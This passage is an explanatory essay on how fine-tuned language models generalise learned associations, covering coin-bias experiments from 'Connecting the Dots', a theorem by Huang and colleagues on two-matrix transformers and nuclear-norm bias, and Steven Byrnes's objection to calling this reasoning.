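| Which side is more likely? | Compare the number with 50% | Read it off directly |
| Is the coin biased? | Compare the number with 50% | Treat links to heads and to tails alike |
| What is the bias? | Read it off directly | Convert a strength into a number |

The published answers fit a link to heads better than a link to the correct number. Both models were better at naming the favoured side than at giving the size of the bias, and GPT-3.5 could not distinguish biased coins from fair ones. A link to the correct number should have made the size easy to state. With a link to heads, the model would have to convert the link's strength into a number, and training would not teach it to do this because training never requires the model to give a number.

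In the simplest version, the strength is the length of a steering vector, and the log-odds of heads are proportional to that length. The vector for a 0.8 coin would then be about 1.6 times as long as the one for a 0.7 coin (log-odds of 1.39 versus 0.85). A fair coin would have a vector of length zero, and a coin that favours tails would have one pointing the opposite way. Shortening the 0.8 coin's vector should smoothly lower the probability of heads to 0.7. If the name were linked to the number 80% instead, there would be no particular reason for a shorter vector to produce 70%.

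### When does an association carry over?

Linking a name to a concept helps only if the link also affects the model's answers to questions that were not in its training data. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves when this happens in a very simple transformer. The training data state where every person lives, but state the language of only some people. For example, the model learns that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. The test is whether it concludes that Raul speaks French.

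The researchers compare two versions of a one-layer transformer. One multiplies two matrices, called the output and value matrices, to get from a person and a relation to an answer. The other merges the two matrices into one. Both versions can represent exactly the same solutions and learn their training data perfectly, but only the version with two matrices gives the right answer about Raul.

The difference comes from which of the many possible solutions training leads to. With a single matrix, gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). With two matrices, it tends towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), which favours matrices whose rows repeat the same pattern.

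A two-by-two example, which is not from the paper, shows the effect. The rows stand for Alice and Raul, and the columns for living in Paris and speaking French. Three entries are 1 because the training data state them, and the fourth, Raul's French, is an unknown *x*:

```
          Paris   French
Alice       1       1
Raul        1       x
```

| Value of *x* | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
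| 0 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The Frobenius norm is smallest when *x* is 0, so the model learns nothing about Raul's French. The nuclear norm is smallest when *x* is 1, which makes Raul's row the same as Alice's.

In the full problem, Huang and colleagues measure how far the score of the right answer exceeds that of a wrong one. They scale the solution so that this margin is at least 1 on the training data. Under certain regularity conditions, the margin on the untrained questions is then at least

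min(√(*m*_train / *m*_test), 1)

Here *m*_train is the number of people in each city whose language appears in the training data, and *m*_test is the number whose language does not. When *m*_train is 1 and *m*_test is 3, as in one of the experiments, the bound is √(1/3), or about 0.58. With the merged matrix, the margin between the right language and any other is zero.

The proof for the two-matrix version assumes that the model always attends equally to the person and the relation. Real transformers learn where to attend and have many layers, but they also keep the output and value matrices separate. Five ordinary language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on similar data, all carried the association over to new people.

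The theorem applies to coins and parities only under the large extra assumption that the model's earlier training supplied the necessary examples. The theorem requires training data that include both kinds of fact for at least some people. The fine-tuning data for coins contain flips but never a stated bias, so *m*_train and the bound are both zero. The earlier training presumably included code and text that describe a random process and also give its probability. Later experiments that taught models to state the biases of some coins, or the weights of some decision-makers, are closer to the theorem's conditions.

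The theorem also doesn't explain how a model gathers evidence. A single sentence states each fact about Alice or Raul in full, but a model has to infer a coin's bias from many flips. At most, the theorem helps explain how a model gets from a learned tendency to an answer about it.

### Is it reasoning?

Steven Byrnes objects to the word "reasoning" based on the same picture of names and concepts, in which each training example slightly strengthens the connection between the two. Once the connection is strong enough, the model can define the named function because it could already define that function before it learned the name. Byrnes thinks that if this counts as reasoning, then so does producing any token.

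A member of the *Connecting the Dots* team agreed that Byrnes's account could explain the results, but replied that learning to predict does not automatically give a model the ability to describe. This fairly corrects the simplest form of the account, in which all the questions become easy once the name activates the right concept. But it doesn't show that the models reasoned, because a weak or imprecise link between the name and the concept would also support predictions better than descriptions.

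Byrnes's account is hard to refute with experiments on functions, because it doesn't require the model to have seen the function before. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models on functions such as *x* + 883 to test whether they relied on familiar examples, and the models still did well. But any model that can discuss adding 883 has the concept in Byrnes's sense.

Huang and colleagues' experiments give a better reason to be careful with the word, because the mechanism itself doesn't distinguish a good inference from a coincidence. They also paired unrelated facts, such as a country and a programming language. Models that had seen both facts for a few people tended to extend the pattern to others, as if living in France were a reason to code in Java. The arbitrary answer that fit the pattern usually ranked higher than it would have if the models had known only what type of answer to give.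 The models made the connection more easily when it was true, which Huang and colleagues attribute to knowledge the models already had.

Evans's broad definition can cover estimating a coin's bias from scattered flips, even if each flip only slightly changes an association. Someone who uses the word only for drawing one conclusion from another would probably not count it.

Parities could satisfy both definitions, because a learner that has only sums of several unknown bits must use what it knows about some variables to find others. But the models in *Connecting the Dots* were also trained on documents that reduce to a single variable, and could have learned every value from those, one association at a time.
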